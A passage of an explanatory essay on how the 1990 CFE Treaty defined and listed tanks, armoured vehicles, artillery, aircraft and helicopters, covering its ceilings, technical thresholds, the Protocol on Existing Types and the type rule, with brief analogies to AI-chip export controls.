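# The CFE Treaty's list of existing weapon types, and AI chips regulated by name or by performance

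## What the CFE Treaty limited and why it had to say what a tank is

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, capped the non-nuclear heavy weapons the two Cold War alliances could keep in Europe. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990: the sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact (Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union). It entered into force on 9 November 1992. Its ceilings applied to battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

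Before the parties could apply a ceiling, they had to agree which weapons counted toward it. They wrote technical definitions, which cover any item that meets stated criteria, and also listed weapon types by name. Officials who restrict exports of AI chips today can likewise set a threshold of computing performance and list specific products.

The treaty's preamble, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), sets out three aims: a stable balance of forces at lower levels than before, an end to unequal holdings that made Europe less stable, and, as a high priority, an end to any party's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive. Most of the imbalance was in the Soviet Union's favor. The White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which President George Bush sent to the US Senate with the treaty, described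 an overwhelming Soviet advantage in numbers that had lasted more than forty years.

The two alliances had talked in Vienna for about fifteen years about limits on troops, but those talks ended in February 1989 without a workable or verifiable scheme. The CFE negotiations started the next month. The negotiators discussed troop limits too, then left them for later talks and concentrated on equipment. They finished in about twenty months.

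### The ceilings

The treaty divided its parties into two groups, matching the two alliances, and set the same overall limits for each group. The parties had 40 months from entry into force to reduce their weapons to those limits.

| Category | Ceiling for each group | Of these, in active units | Ceiling for any one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
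| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

States had to keep tanks, armoured vehicles and guns above the active-unit figure in designated storage sites. The last column shows the limits under the "sufficiency rule", which barred any state from holding more than roughly a third of everything the treaty allowed in Europe. In practice the rule affected only the Soviet Union. Further limits applied to smaller zones inside Europe, so that neither side could mass its permitted tanks in the centre or on the flanks.

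The treaty set ceilings for each group of states, which the group divided among its members, and each state was responsible only for its own share. The Warsaw Pact ceased to exist as a military alliance in March 1991, before the treaty entered into force, but the states' obligations survived because neither alliance was a party to the treaty.

The drafters originally meant to make the combined total for both groups, 40,000 tanks, binding as well. They dropped the idea because, according to the White House papers, one state's extra tank could have pushed the total over the limit and put all 22 parties in breach, including the United States. They put the combined figures in the preamble instead, as an aspiration.

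### Why a ceiling needs an agreed count

A limit of 20,000 tanks does little if each government decides for itself what a tank is. An army with a thousand more than its share could destroy them, which is expensive and which its generals would oppose, or keep them by declaring them assault guns. Its neighbours would be tempted to count any tracked vehicle with a gun as a tank. Without an agreed definition, the two sides could reach different counts even if both were honest.

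Governments had to know which types of armoured combat vehicle they owned, as well as whether they owned any, because the treaty set separate limits for some types. Of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles allowed to a group, at most 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles (troop carriers with a cannon) or heavy armament combat vehicles (which carry a bigger gun), and at most 1,500 of those 18,000 could be the heavy kind. A group that used its full allowance therefore had to include at least 12,000 armoured personnel carriers.

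Soon after signing, the Soviet Union claimed that the ceilings did not cover tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery belonging to its naval infantry, coastal defence forces, Strategic Rocket Forces and civil defence organisations. The other 21 signatories disagreed. *Article III*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the State Department commentary on the counting rules, records that the dispute blocked progress towards ratification for several months. The parties settled it in June 1991 with two legally binding statements. The Soviet Union promised to keep its holdings, including the naval infantry, coastal defence and civil defence equipment, within the treaty's limits. It also accepted separate limits for the Strategic Rocket Forces and agreed to follow the broad counting rule in future.

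That dispute was over who held the weapons, but a dispute over what counts as a weapon can do the same damage. There are two obvious ways to prevent one.

An apartment building that wants to keep out large dogs could use a technical definition or a named list. A technical definition, such as a ban on any dog over 25 kilograms, applies to every breed, including ones the landlord has never heard of, but somebody has to weigh the dogs, and owners of dogs just over the limit will dispute the measurement. The porter can apply a named list, such as a ban on Rottweilers and Dobermans, at a glance and with less to argue about, but it allows equally large dogs of other breeds until the landlord adds those breeds.

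Article II of the CFE Treaty defines each category of equipment, such as battle tanks, which it defines by weight, gun and purpose. The treaty's Protocol on Existing Types (POET) also lists by name the equipment types in service at signature, such as the American M-60 tank.

### Limited by the treaty, or only subject to it

Two phrases in the treaty sound interchangeable and are not. Equipment *limited by* the treaty counts against the ceilings in the table above. Equipment *subject to* the treaty is a wider class. It includes all the limited equipment, plus several kinds that the parties had to report to one another but that did not use up any of those ceilings: primary trainer aircraft, unarmed trainer aircraft, combat support helicopters, unarmed transport helicopters, armoured vehicles that carry and lay bridges, and "look-alikes". (The bridge-layers had a small cap of their own for active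 units.)

States report look-alikes even though these vehicles do not count toward the treaty's limits. A look-alike has the same chassis as a troop carrier or infantry fighting vehicle and resembles it from outside, but it was built or altered so that it cannot carry an infantry squad, and it has no gun of 20 millimetres or more. An inspector could easily mistake look-alikes for troop carriers, so undeclared ones would look like violations. The opposite risk is probably worse, since a state could pass off real troop carriers as harmless variants that nobody had ever described. Reporting addresses both risks, though it requires some paperwork. The treaty treats armoured ambulances neither as combat vehicles nor as look-alikes, out of regard for their special status under the Geneva Convention.

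Equipment could also move from one class to the other. A multi-purpose attack helicopter counted against the ceiling of 2,000. If its owner followed the treaty's procedure for removing its ability to fire guided weapons, it became a combat support helicopter. It then no longer counted against the ceiling, but the owner still had to report it.

### Where the rules applied, and to whose equipment

The treaty's limits applied only in the *area of application*, the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, including their European islands. In the Soviet Union, the area ended at the Ural River and the Caspian Sea. In Turkey, it excluded the south-east of the country. The United States and Canada were full parties but had no home territory in the area, so the treaty covered only their forces in Europe.

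A boundary like this gives a state a reason to move surplus equipment across it. The treaty limited the benefit of doing so by requiring each state to calculate its cuts from what it held in the area at signature or at entry into force, whichever was greater, and then destroy the excess or convert it to a permitted use. Moving tanks east after November 1990 therefore did not remove the duty to destroy or convert an equal number. For equipment already beyond the Urals, the other parties had only a Soviet political statement, which was not legally binding.

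The last term, *in service*, causes the most confusion, because it does not mean "counted". To see the difference it helps to start with the counting rule. Article III counts every tank, armoured combat vehicle, gun, combat aircraft and attack helicopter in the area, whoever holds it, and then makes seven exceptions. A state could leave out equipment that

- was still in manufacture or factory testing,
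- served only for research and development,
- belonged to a historical collection,
- awaited disposal after decommissioning,
- awaited export or refurbishment for export,
- belonged, if it was an armoured combat vehicle or a multi-purpose attack helicopter, to an internal security force such as a paramilitary police, or
- was crossing the area on its way elsewhere, for no more than seven days.

A state could use these exceptions only in line with its normal practice. The commentary reproduced by FAS gives the example of a country that has kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then declares 500. The other parties could treat that as a breach. They could also require a state to explain itself if it reported unusually high numbers of exempt items in more than two consecutive annual exchanges.

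Equipment is in service if it is in the area, does not belong to an internal security force and does not fall under one of the Article III exceptions. This usually, but not always, gives the same answer as the counting rule. The exception for internal security forces does not cover tanks, so a tank in a paramilitary unit counts even though it is not in service. Conversely, the Soviet Union could leave out of the count up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters fitted for reconnaissance and similar work, although they were in service under any reading.

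A state had to notify the others when a new type entered service with its armed forces, and a type that never did so did not need an entry on the named list. France's VBC-90, a heavy armament combat vehicle, is missing from the list because only France's paramilitary forces had it. France still had to include it in the exchange of information, so the treaty could apply to a vehicle that was not on the list.

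The Joint Consultative Group, in which every party had a seat, dealt with doubts of this kind. Under FAS's *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group*, it met in Vienna twice a year and kept its proceedings confidential. It updated the lists, answered technical questions and took up disputes. It could decide only by consensus, so a single objection could block a decision.

### Where the treaty stands now

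The treaty worked for its first decade or so. By the mid-1990s the parties had destroyed some 60,000 heavy weapons, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) puts the total after twenty years at more than 72,000 pieces of equipment and reports over 5,500 on-site inspections.

The treaty later broke down in stages. The parties agreed an adapted version in 1999 to fit a Europe without the Warsaw Pact, but most of them declined to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Moldova and Georgia. Russia suspended the treaty with effect from 12 December 2007. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the official record kept by the Netherlands as depositary, documents the dispute that followed. The United States and others objected that the treaty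 had no clause allowing suspension, and Russia replied that a right to withdraw must include the lesser right to suspend. In late 2011 the NATO parties stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspections, but continued to apply the treaty among themselves.

Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, and its withdrawal took effect on 7 November. NATO announced that the allied parties intended to suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". The American suspension took effect on 7 December 2023. Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, explained that it would be unacceptable for the treaty to constrain the allies and not Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine with the forces the treaty was meant to limit. Germany's suspension followed on 8 April 2024, and Spain, the last NATO party to act, sent its notice that July.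 Belarus, Georgia and Moldova have also suspended the treaty, and Kazakhstan gave notice of suspension on 2 December 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no such notice from Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine.

The treaty still exists legally because suspending it did not end it, and the German Federal Foreign Office holds that the parties could in principle start applying it again. In practice it limits very little, and Simonet calls it defunct. Russia said it left because of NATO's enlargement, the unratified 1999 agreement and arms transfers between other parties. The allies cited the war and the loss of reciprocity. Neither side blamed the definitions or the list of types, so the treaty's collapse is weak evidence about how well they worked.

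## How the treaty defined weapons by measurement and purpose

Article II defines most ground weapons both by purpose and by weight or gun size. A tank, for example, is a well-protected vehicle that fights other armour with a high-velocity gun. It must also be tracked, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and have a gun with a calibre (bore width) of at least 75 mm. The table gives the main criteria for five kinds of equipment, taken from the treaty text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published.

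| Term | Measured criteria | Purpose or role |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tank | Tracks; at least 16.5 tonnes unladen; a gun of at least 75 mm that turns through 360 degrees | Heavy direct fire against armoured and other targets; not "primarily" for carrying combat troops |
| Armoured personnel carrier | "As a rule", a weapon under 20 mm | Carrying a combat infantry squad |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | A cannon of at least 20 mm | "Primarily" carrying a combat infantry squad, who can "normally" fire from inside |
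| Heavy armament combat vehicle | A direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm; at least 6 tonnes unladen | None of its own: anything that passes the measurements and is not a tank, carrier or infantry fighting vehicle |
| Artillery | At least 100 mm | "Primarily" indirect fire against ground targets |

A gunner using direct fire aims at a target in view, while a crew using indirect fire sends shells in an arc toward a target they usually cannot see.

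The treaty's definitions of combat aircraft and attack helicopters contain no numerical thresholds. A combat aircraft is one "armed and equipped to engage targets", or any version of such an aircraft that does other military work. A state must therefore still count a fighter after replacing its bombs with cameras. An attack helicopter must be able to use guided weapons and have an integrated system for aiming them. Inspectors can check for this equipment without taking measurements.

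### Why the figures need a description beside them

The American M109 is a tracked vehicle that weighs well over 20 tonnes and carries a 155 mm gun in a fully rotating turret. It meets every measured criterion for a tank, but it is a howitzer, built to shell targets many kilometres away, and the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists it as artillery. It does not count as a tank only because the treaty's general description of a tank specifies a high-velocity gun for direct fire.

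The description alone would not work either. It requires "a high level of self-protection" and high cross-country mobility, but Article II sets no number for these, so two honest officers could disagree about whether a lightly armoured vehicle meets the description.

According to the State Department's analysis in the White House papers, negotiators wrote the figures to sort the vehicles already in service, and every tank on the Protocol's list meets them. They wrote the general description to cover later technology, and the department held that it takes precedence over the figures. The only sign of this ranking in Article II is that the drafters indented the figures beneath the description. A government that disagreed with the American reading could point out that the indented sentence begins "Battle tanks are tracked armoured fighting vehicles", which looks like a requirement.

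### Unladen weight

A tank weighs more when loaded for combat than when empty, by about two tonnes in the case of the French AMX-30. That difference hardly matters for a tank of about 36 tonnes, but it could decide the category of a vehicle near the 16.5-tonne line. If the treaty's limit had been written only as "weight", a state could have weighed its light tanks with empty fuel tanks and ammunition racks while its neighbours weighed the same vehicles ready for battle.

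Article II therefore defines *unladen weight*, which leaves out

- ammunition,
- fuel, oil and lubricants,
- removable reactive armour (explosive blocks on the outside of a vehicle that disrupt an incoming warhead),
- spare parts, tools and accessories,
- removable snorkelling equipment, which lets a tank drive through deep water, and
- the crew and their personal kit.

A state gains nothing by removing these items before a weighing, because they do not count towards the weight. The exclusion also lets a state add reactive armour to a vehicle just under 16.5 tonnes in a crisis without the treaty counting it as a tank. The exclusions do not mention ordinary bolt-on steel plates, so on a plain reading their weight counts.

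Only tanks and heavy armament combat vehicles have a weight threshold. For every model of both, each state had to give the others the unladen weight and the calibre of the main gun, and was responsible for the accuracy of its own figures. An inspector can check a calibre with a ruler and see whether a gun sits in a turret, but checking unladen weight requires emptying the vehicle and putting it on a weighbridge.

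### The tank definition on real vehicles

The M-41, an American light tank of 1951, clearly meets the definition of a battle tank, and the Protocol lists it as one. According to AFV Database, a reference site on armoured vehicles, it has a combat weight of 23.2 tonnes and a 76 mm gun, one millimetre above the 75 mm threshold, in a turret with 360 degrees of traverse. It has tracks, and its four seats are for the crew. The combat weight includes fuel, shells and men, but these would have to weigh almost seven tonnes for the M-41 to fall below the weight threshold without them.

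The older M-24 is much closer to the definition of a tank. According to AFV Database's *Light Tank M24 Chaffee*, it has a 75 mm gun, which just meets the requirement, a turret that turns 360 degrees, and a combat weight of 18.4 tonnes. The Protocol lists it as a heavy armament combat vehicle, although these features alone would suggest a tank.

A rough calculation shows how unladen weight could make the difference:

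| Item | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Combat weight | 18.4 tonnes |
| 420 litres of petrol | −0.3 tonnes |
| 48 rounds for the main gun, at about 9 kg each | −0.4 tonnes |
| Machine-gun ammunition | −0.2 tonnes |
| Five crew with their kit, at about 100 kg each | −0.5 tonnes |
| Remainder | 17.0 tonnes |

The M-24 is still half a tonne too heavy. Oil, tools, spare track, tow cables and other spare parts and accessories have yet to be deducted, and together they could plausibly make up that half tonne, though it would be close. A second reference site, Tanks in World War 2, lists the M-24 at 17.58 tonnes without stating whether that is loaded or empty. If it is the loaded weight, the same deductions bring the vehicle down to about 16.2 tonnes and it is not a tank. If it is the empty weight, the M-24 passes all the measured tests for a tank and the Protocol lists it in the wrong category.

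The M-24's weight is a more likely reason for its exclusion than its armour. A state could argue that the tank lacks the "high level of protection" in the general description, because its hull armour is nowhere thicker than 2.5 centimetres. But the State Department wrote that the parties had tied each list directly to its definition, and the parties used the figures to sort existing vehicles.

From 1973, Norway had 54 of its M-24s rebuilt as NM-116 tank hunters, with a French 90 mm gun and a diesel engine, according to TracesOfWar's *NM116 Panserjager*. The Protocol lists the NM-116 as a battle tank, unlike the original M-24. The bigger gun cannot explain the change under the measured tests, because the original 75 mm gun already passed. If the M-24 was just under 16.5 tonnes, a few hundred extra kilograms from the rebuild would have been enough to move it into the battle tank category. The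 published figures do not settle this. TracesOfWar gives the NM-116 a weight of 40,500 pounds, exactly the combat weight that AFV Database gives for the original M-24, so someone may have copied the old number.

The West German JPK-90 is not a tank under the treaty because its gun cannot traverse 360 degrees. It has tracks, weighs more than 25 tonnes and carries a 90 mm gun, so it is heavier than the M-41 and has a larger gun. But the gun is mounted in the front of the hull instead of a turret and swings only a little to each side, so the driver has to turn the whole vehicle for a bigger change of aim. The Protocol lists it as a heavy armament combat vehicle. The Soviet SU-100, with a 100 mm gun in the hull, is in the same category for the same reason, as is the ISU-152, a Soviet assault gun of the Second World War that weighs around 45 tonnes.

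There is some sense in leaving a 45-tonne armoured vehicle with a 152 mm gun out of the tank count, since a vehicle that must turn to aim is less useful in the kind of surprise attack the treaty was meant to prevent. States also gained little from the exclusion, because a heavily armed vehicle that did not meet the tank definition usually counted as a heavy armament combat vehicle, a category capped at 1,500 for each group. That limit was tighter than the one on tanks, so states had little reason to relabel tanks or build turretless ones.

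### Purpose, and the words that soften it

Purpose is harder to determine than weight. A personnel carrier is an armoured vehicle "designed and equipped to transport a combat infantry squad", but Article II does not give the number of soldiers in a squad, which differs between armies. A vehicle with six seats in the back might carry a full squad in one army and part of a squad in another. It might also be a missile carrier with seats for its crew. The vehicle's owner controls the records of what the designer intended.

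"Primarily" has the same weakness. If a vehicle carries soldiers, missiles and a large gun, somebody has to decide which of these is its main job. Article II offers a little help by describing roles: tanks are the principal weapon of tank formations, and infantry fighting vehicles are the principal weapon of mechanised infantry. But an army decides for itself which vehicles go to which formation, so the owner controls that evidence as well. (For look-alikes the drafters used a physical test, whether a squad can ride inside.)

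The words "as a rule" and "normally" leave room for argument. A personnel carrier has, as a rule, a weapon smaller than 20 mm. A state could call a carrier with a 25 mm cannon an exception and still count it as a personnel carrier, which would keep it out of the limit of 18,000 on the more heavily armed kinds. The parties did not sort existing vehicles this way. The Protocol lists the YPR-765 as a personnel carrier, but it lists the version with a 25 mm cannon as an infantry fighting vehicle.

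The qualifiers also block some easy ways to evade the definitions. By definition, an infantry fighting vehicle "normally" lets the soldiers inside fire out, which they usually do through small ports in the hull. Without that word, a state could have welded the ports shut and declared that its vehicles no longer met the definition. Armies also cover firing ports for reasons unrelated to evasion. Extra armour covered the American Bradley's side ports in the late 1980s, and the Bradley remained an infantry fighting vehicle.

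Some vehicles fall between the definitions. Britain's Scimitar, for example, is an armoured scout vehicle with a 30 mm cannon. It has no room for an infantry squad, so it is neither a personnel carrier nor an infantry fighting vehicle, and its gun is too small for a heavy armament combat vehicle. The Protocol does not list it, but does list the Scorpion, which has the same basic hull and a 76 mm gun. The State Department thought the broad definition of an armoured combat vehicle (armoured, self-propelled, able to cross country) took precedence over the three narrower ones, so the Scimitar might have counted as an armoured combat vehicle. The parties evidently did not apply the definition that way.

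### Weapons that did not exist yet

A definition can apply to a weapon that nobody has built. The treaty counts equipment "as defined in Article II", and the White House told the Senate in its papers that the limits would cover equipment developed in the future. The definition of a combat aircraft refers to "other weapons of destruction", which, according to the American analysis, include weapons that fire no projectile.

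The drafters also wrote two clauses for developments they expected. The measured tank criteria require tracks, but Italy was developing the Centauro, a wheeled vehicle with a large gun. Under the clause on wheeled vehicles, any that enter service and meet all the other criteria also count as tanks. The negotiators had agreed that the Centauro would count as a tank once Italian forces began to use it. The words "entering into service" limit the clause to future vehicles, so it did not apply to wheeled gun vehicles that armies already had, such as the French AMX-10RC, which the Protocol lists as a heavy armament combat vehicle.

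Under the other clause, "any future large calibre direct fire system" counts as artillery if it has an effective secondary capability for indirect fire. Antitank and anti-aircraft guns are built for direct fire, so they do not otherwise count as artillery. Without the clause, a state could buy large numbers of a new antitank or anti-aircraft gun that could also shell distant targets well, and so have uncounted artillery.

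The words "future" and "effective" reflect a bargain over a Soviet 100 mm antitank gun that could fire indirectly, but not accurately. The negotiators agreed to leave it out, though they did list an older Soviet 100 mm weapon, the BS-3 field gun. The treaty does not state how accurate a new gun's indirect fire would have to be to count as "effective", so the parties would have had to settle that when the gun appeared.

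For developments that no clause foresaw, the State Department relied on the general description. For example, it said a new armoured vehicle that did a tank's job with a gun smaller than 75 mm but more powerful "might very well be deemed a battle tank", and the Joint Consultative Group could change the figures to include it. The general description gave other parties grounds to raise the matter, but the group needed consensus, so the vehicle's owner could block the change.

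### Staying under a threshold

A published threshold lets designers build weapons that fall just below it. The treaty's artillery threshold is 100 mm, and in 1993 engineers at Stalowa Wola in Poland began work on a 98 mm mortar. The treaty limited Poland to 1,610 artillery pieces. A 98 mm mortar did not count toward that limit, but it could do part of the job of the 120 mm mortars that did. Slovakia also developed a 98 mm mortar. Chip designers later did much the same with American limits on computing performance.

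*60 mm moździerze*, a paper by Henczel from the Polish mortar maker Zakłady Mechaniczne Tarnów, attributes the disbanding of eleven Polish artillery brigades and thirty-seven regiments to the treaty limit, and argues that the cuts made room for mortars to take over some of the artillery's work. The 98 mm mortar, just below the treaty's calibre threshold, is stronger evidence of design around that threshold than the 60 mm mortar Henczel describes, which replaced old Soviet 82 mm mortars that the treaty had never counted.

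The Polish mortar broke no rule. The treaty describes artillery as large-calibre systems for indirect fire, and the next sentence defines "large calibre" as 100 mm and above, so another party would have had little basis for an objection. The mortar also did little damage to the treaty. Its makers had to accept a smaller bomb than a 120 mm mortar fires, and Poland built only about a hundred of them, the first of which reached the army in 2003.

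## How the list of named types worked

Article II defines what counts as a battle tank. The Protocol on Existing Types classifies each type that was in service when the parties signed, so nobody had to weigh an M-48 to find out how to count it. According to the State Department's analysis of the Protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the lists clarify which weapons in Europe the definitions cover.

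The Protocol has four sections and an annex:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Section I | Types limited by the treaty: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters |
| Section II | Types that states reported but did not count against those limits: look-alikes, primary trainer aircraft, combat support helicopters, unarmed transport helicopters and armoured bridge-layers |
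| Section III | The photographs and technical data each state owed the others |
| Section IV | The duty to notify new types and update the lists |
| Annex | The categories of data, and instructions for the photographer |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, part of a history of the treaty's inspections, counts over 240 types in Section I, including 24 types of tank, 55 of combat aircraft, 17 of attack helicopter and more than 100 of artillery. The 22 states declared 201,005 weapons of these types at signature, or roughly 800 for each type. The history counts entries, and some names appear twice, so the 24 tank entries cover only 21 types.

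### Two columns without headings

The names repeat because every list has two columns. The columns have no headings, but the left one generally lists the equipment of the sixteen NATO states and the right one that of the six Warsaw Pact states. The Protocol does not state this division, and the State Department told the Senate that the 22 parties had not formally agreed to it.

The Soviet T-72 tank is in both columns because Germany took over the East German army's weapons when it reunified on 3 October 1990, less than seven weeks before the signing. For the same reason, the NATO column also includes the T-54 and T-55 tanks, the MiG-21, MiG-23 and MiG-29 fighters, the Mi-24 attack helicopter and several Soviet troop carriers and howitzers.

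On a plain reading, the column a weapon was listed in made no difference to how it counted. The sentence under each list covers every type "listed above", in either column. The T-62, for example, is only in the right-hand column, but if a NATO army had bought one, it would have counted as a battle tank immediately. So when Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their T-72s did not need a new entry.

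The same machine could also appear under two names. The French Alouette III is in the left column, and the IAR-316, the same helicopter built under licence in Romania, is in the right.

The artillery lists are the easiest to misread, because they also sort weapons by calibre. One web copy of the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* misplaces the calibres, so that the M115, a 203 mm howitzer, appears under 175 mm. The official British print, from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, lists the M115 correctly under 203 mm. However, it lists the BM-22/27 rocket launcher at 220 mm and the Uragan 9P140 at 280 mm, although reference works usually treat these as Western and Soviet names for one 220 mm launcher. This discrepancy seems to come from the treaty itself. It had no effect on the count, since anything of 100 mm or more was artillery.

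### The type rule

The tank list has a single entry for the M-60. The United States had several versions, including the M-60A1, the M-60A1 Rise/Passive and the M-60A3, which differed slightly but looked much the same from outside. A sentence below the list makes every model and version of a listed tank a battle tank of that type. The State Department called this the "type rule".

According to its analysis, the drafters adopted the rule to avoid long lists of variants. The rule also removes an easy way to cheat. A state that gave its M-60s a new engine and a new designation would have to tell the other parties about the new version, but it would still have as many tanks as before.

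The rule works only if people can tell a new version from a new type, but Article II defines 25 terms without defining "type", "model" or "version". The drafters seem to have followed the names that armies and manufacturers already used, which were inconsistent. The Soviet SU-17, SU-20 and SU-22 have separate entries, though the SU-20 and SU-22 are export versions of the SU-17, while the American M2 and M3 Bradley share an entry. This did little harm in Section I, because the SU-20 counted as a combat aircraft whether it was a type or a version.

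Unlike Section I, Section II has no type rule beneath its lists, although the State Department wrote as if the rule applied to both. The treaty therefore brings variants of a type named in Section I under the ceilings but does not automatically exempt variants of a type named in Section II. The omission may have been useful, because Section II lists the British Hawk as a primary trainer, and its manufacturer had also developed a single-seat fighter from it, the Hawk 200. If every version of a listed trainer automatically counted as a trainer, a state could have bought a squadron of Hawk 200s without using up any of its aircraft limit.

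### Troop carriers and their look-alikes

Armies use the same troop carrier hull to hold an infantry squad, a radio station, a mortar, a repair crew or a command post. All of these vehicles would have counted as personnel carriers under an unmodified type rule. A general exemption for vehicles that "do not carry troops" would have let each state decide which of its vehicles qualified.

The drafters kept the type rule but exempted some vehicles by name. All models and versions of a listed personnel carrier count as personnel carriers unless Section II lists them as look-alikes. The same rule applies to infantry fighting vehicles, which have their own list of look-alikes.

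The State Department explained the rule with the BTR-40, a small wheeled Soviet carrier from the early 1950s. Section I lists the BTR-40, and Section II lists one look-alike for it, a command post called the BTR-40 CP. Every BTR-40 except the CP counts toward the ceilings, even one that resembles a look-alike or cannot serve as a troop carrier.

The Soviet army had such a vehicle, the BTR-40A, an anti-aircraft version of the BTR-40 with a pair of 14.5 mm machine guns mounted where the soldiers would otherwise sit. It had no gun of 20 mm or more, and if the mounting left no room for a squad, it met Article II's description of a look-alike. But its name is not on the list, so under the American reading any that remained in Europe counted as personnel carriers.

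This rule makes the owner responsible for getting its odd vehicles onto the list, where the other 21 parties can see them. The owner is the right party to do this, even if the rule looks harsh, because it knows what the vehicles are for and has a reason to want them excluded. If it forgets one, it overcounts its own forces. Exempting vehicles by description would have led to undercounts instead, and the neighbours would have had to find them.

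The price was a very long list. The print has 50 entries for personnel carriers and, by a rough count, more than 180 for their look-alikes. The American M113 alone has 21. Many of the names are abbreviations such as ARTOBS and MORTFC, apparently for artillery observation and mortar fire control. The Czechoslovak and Polish OT-64 has fourteen, one of which is simply "PROPAGANDA". (The Soviet MT-LB has a footnote of its own, the product of a dispute during the negotiations.)

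Some "look-alikes" were more dangerous than the name suggests. Article II bars them from having a cannon or gun of 20 mm or more but does not mention missiles. The list therefore includes M113s with TOW anti-tank missiles, several carriers with the European MILAN missile, and the British Striker, which was built to destroy tanks at long range. Each of these could do more damage to an armoured attack than a personnel carrier with a machine gun, yet only the personnel carrier counted toward the treaty's limits. The exemption was generous, though it had some logic, because a surprise attack needs infantry that can keep up with the tanks.

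Some vehicles that did not count in one category carried weapons that counted in another. The M106 is an M113 that carries a mortar. It is on the look-alike list with either a 4.2-inch (107 mm) or an 81 mm mortar, so it does not count as an armoured combat vehicle. The 4.2-inch mortar still counts as artillery, because the artillery list has an entry for it "ground mounted or on M106 armoured vehicle". The 81 mm mortar is below the artillery threshold, so it does not count.

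British figures give an idea of how much equipment the exception covered. The Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2014) reports 352 Warrior infantry fighting vehicles on 1 January 2014, all of which counted, and another 126 Warriors as look-alikes: 36 for the artillery, 69 for repair and 21 for recovery. Over its whole fleet in the treaty area, Britain declared 1,189 armoured combat vehicles and 608 look-alikes, so about a third of these vehicles were outside the ceiling because of the names on a list.

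### How finely a name could cut

When the models in an equipment family did not all belong in one category, the drafters split the family by designation, and the designations sometimes differ by only one letter.

| Entry | Category | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Jet A | Combat aircraft | Counts |
| Alpha Jet E | Primary trainer | Reported only |
| YPR-765 | Personnel carrier | Counts |
| YPR-765 (25mm) | Infantry fighting vehicle | Counts, also toward the sub-limit of 18,000 |
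| YPR-765 MILAN | Look-alike | Reported only |
| AMX-13 VTT | Personnel carrier | Counts |
| AMX-13 | Heavy armament combat vehicle | Counts, also toward the sub-limits of 18,000 and 1,500 |
| Fennec AS 550 C-2 | Multi-purpose attack helicopter | Counts |
| Fennec AS 555 A | Combat support helicopter | Reported only |

France and West Germany developed the Alpha Jet together. West Germany flew the A model, a light attack aircraft, and France used the E model, which had the same airframe, as a trainer. If the list had named the Alpha Jet without specifying the model, every French trainer would have counted as a combat aircraft under the type rule.

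According to *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, the NATO states wanted to define combat aircraft by capability, so that anything able to fly and deliver munitions would count. The Warsaw Pact states preferred to sort aircraft by mission and leave out defensive interceptors and combat aircraft that served as trainers. NATO feared that these exclusions would let states legally keep combat aircraft outside the treaty's limits. The interceptors ended up on the list of combat aircraft, but trainers remained hard to classify because most jet trainers can carry some weapons.

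Article II excludes primary trainers from combat aircraft but does not define "primary trainer". The only definition is in the Protocol, as the White House papers point out. The heading of the list there describes aircraft built for primary flying training, with no more armament than pupils need to learn the basics of weapon delivery. A list heading also defines unarmed transport helicopters. In these two cases the drafters had to write a small technical definition inside the named list, so the two methods were not fully separate.

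The type rule also covered two-seat versions of Soviet fighters, so a MiG-21U counted as a MiG-21 even though air forces used it mainly to teach pilots. A separate protocol named seven such versions, including the MiG-21U, the MiG-23U and the SU-17U, and allowed a state to disarm up to 550 of them and remove them from the count. No more than 130 could be MiG-25Us. The negotiators did not define "combat-capable trainer" for this purpose. They generally understood that two-cockpit versions were candidates, and then bargained over which ones to name. Unlike the lists of existing types, this list could not be revised. The NATO states listed none of their own aircraft, because their two-seat F-16s and similar aircraft were fully capable of combat and too valuable to disarm.

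Some entries conflict if the rules are read literally. The rule under the list of personnel carriers makes every version of the YPR-765 a personnel carrier unless it is a look-alike. The version with a 25 mm cannon is not a look-alike, so the rule makes it a personnel carrier even though it also belongs to another category. The AMX-13 entries raise the same problem, since the VTT is a troop carrier on the chassis of the AMX-13 light tank. The problem is worse for bridge-layers. Section II lists the "M60 AVLB", a bridge-layer on the hull of the M-60, but the type rule for tanks has no exception for anything in Section II, so a lawyer could argue that the bridge-layer is a tank.

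The parties evidently assumed that the more specific entry prevailed. The Protocol does not state this rule, but the separate entries would have no purpose without it.

### Helicopters on two lists

For some helicopters, the name alone could not determine whether the treaty counted them. An army could buy Soviet Mi-8s as transports, fit some of them with guided anti-tank missiles, and keep calling them all Mi-8s. The drafters therefore put the Mi-8 on two lists, as a multi-purpose attack helicopter, which counts toward the treaty's limits, and as a combat support helicopter, which does not. Eight of the twelve entries for multi-purpose attack helicopters, including the A-109, the Alouette III and the Wessex, have a counterpart on the combat support list.

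The equipment on each helicopter decided the matter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* sets out how states had to sort them:

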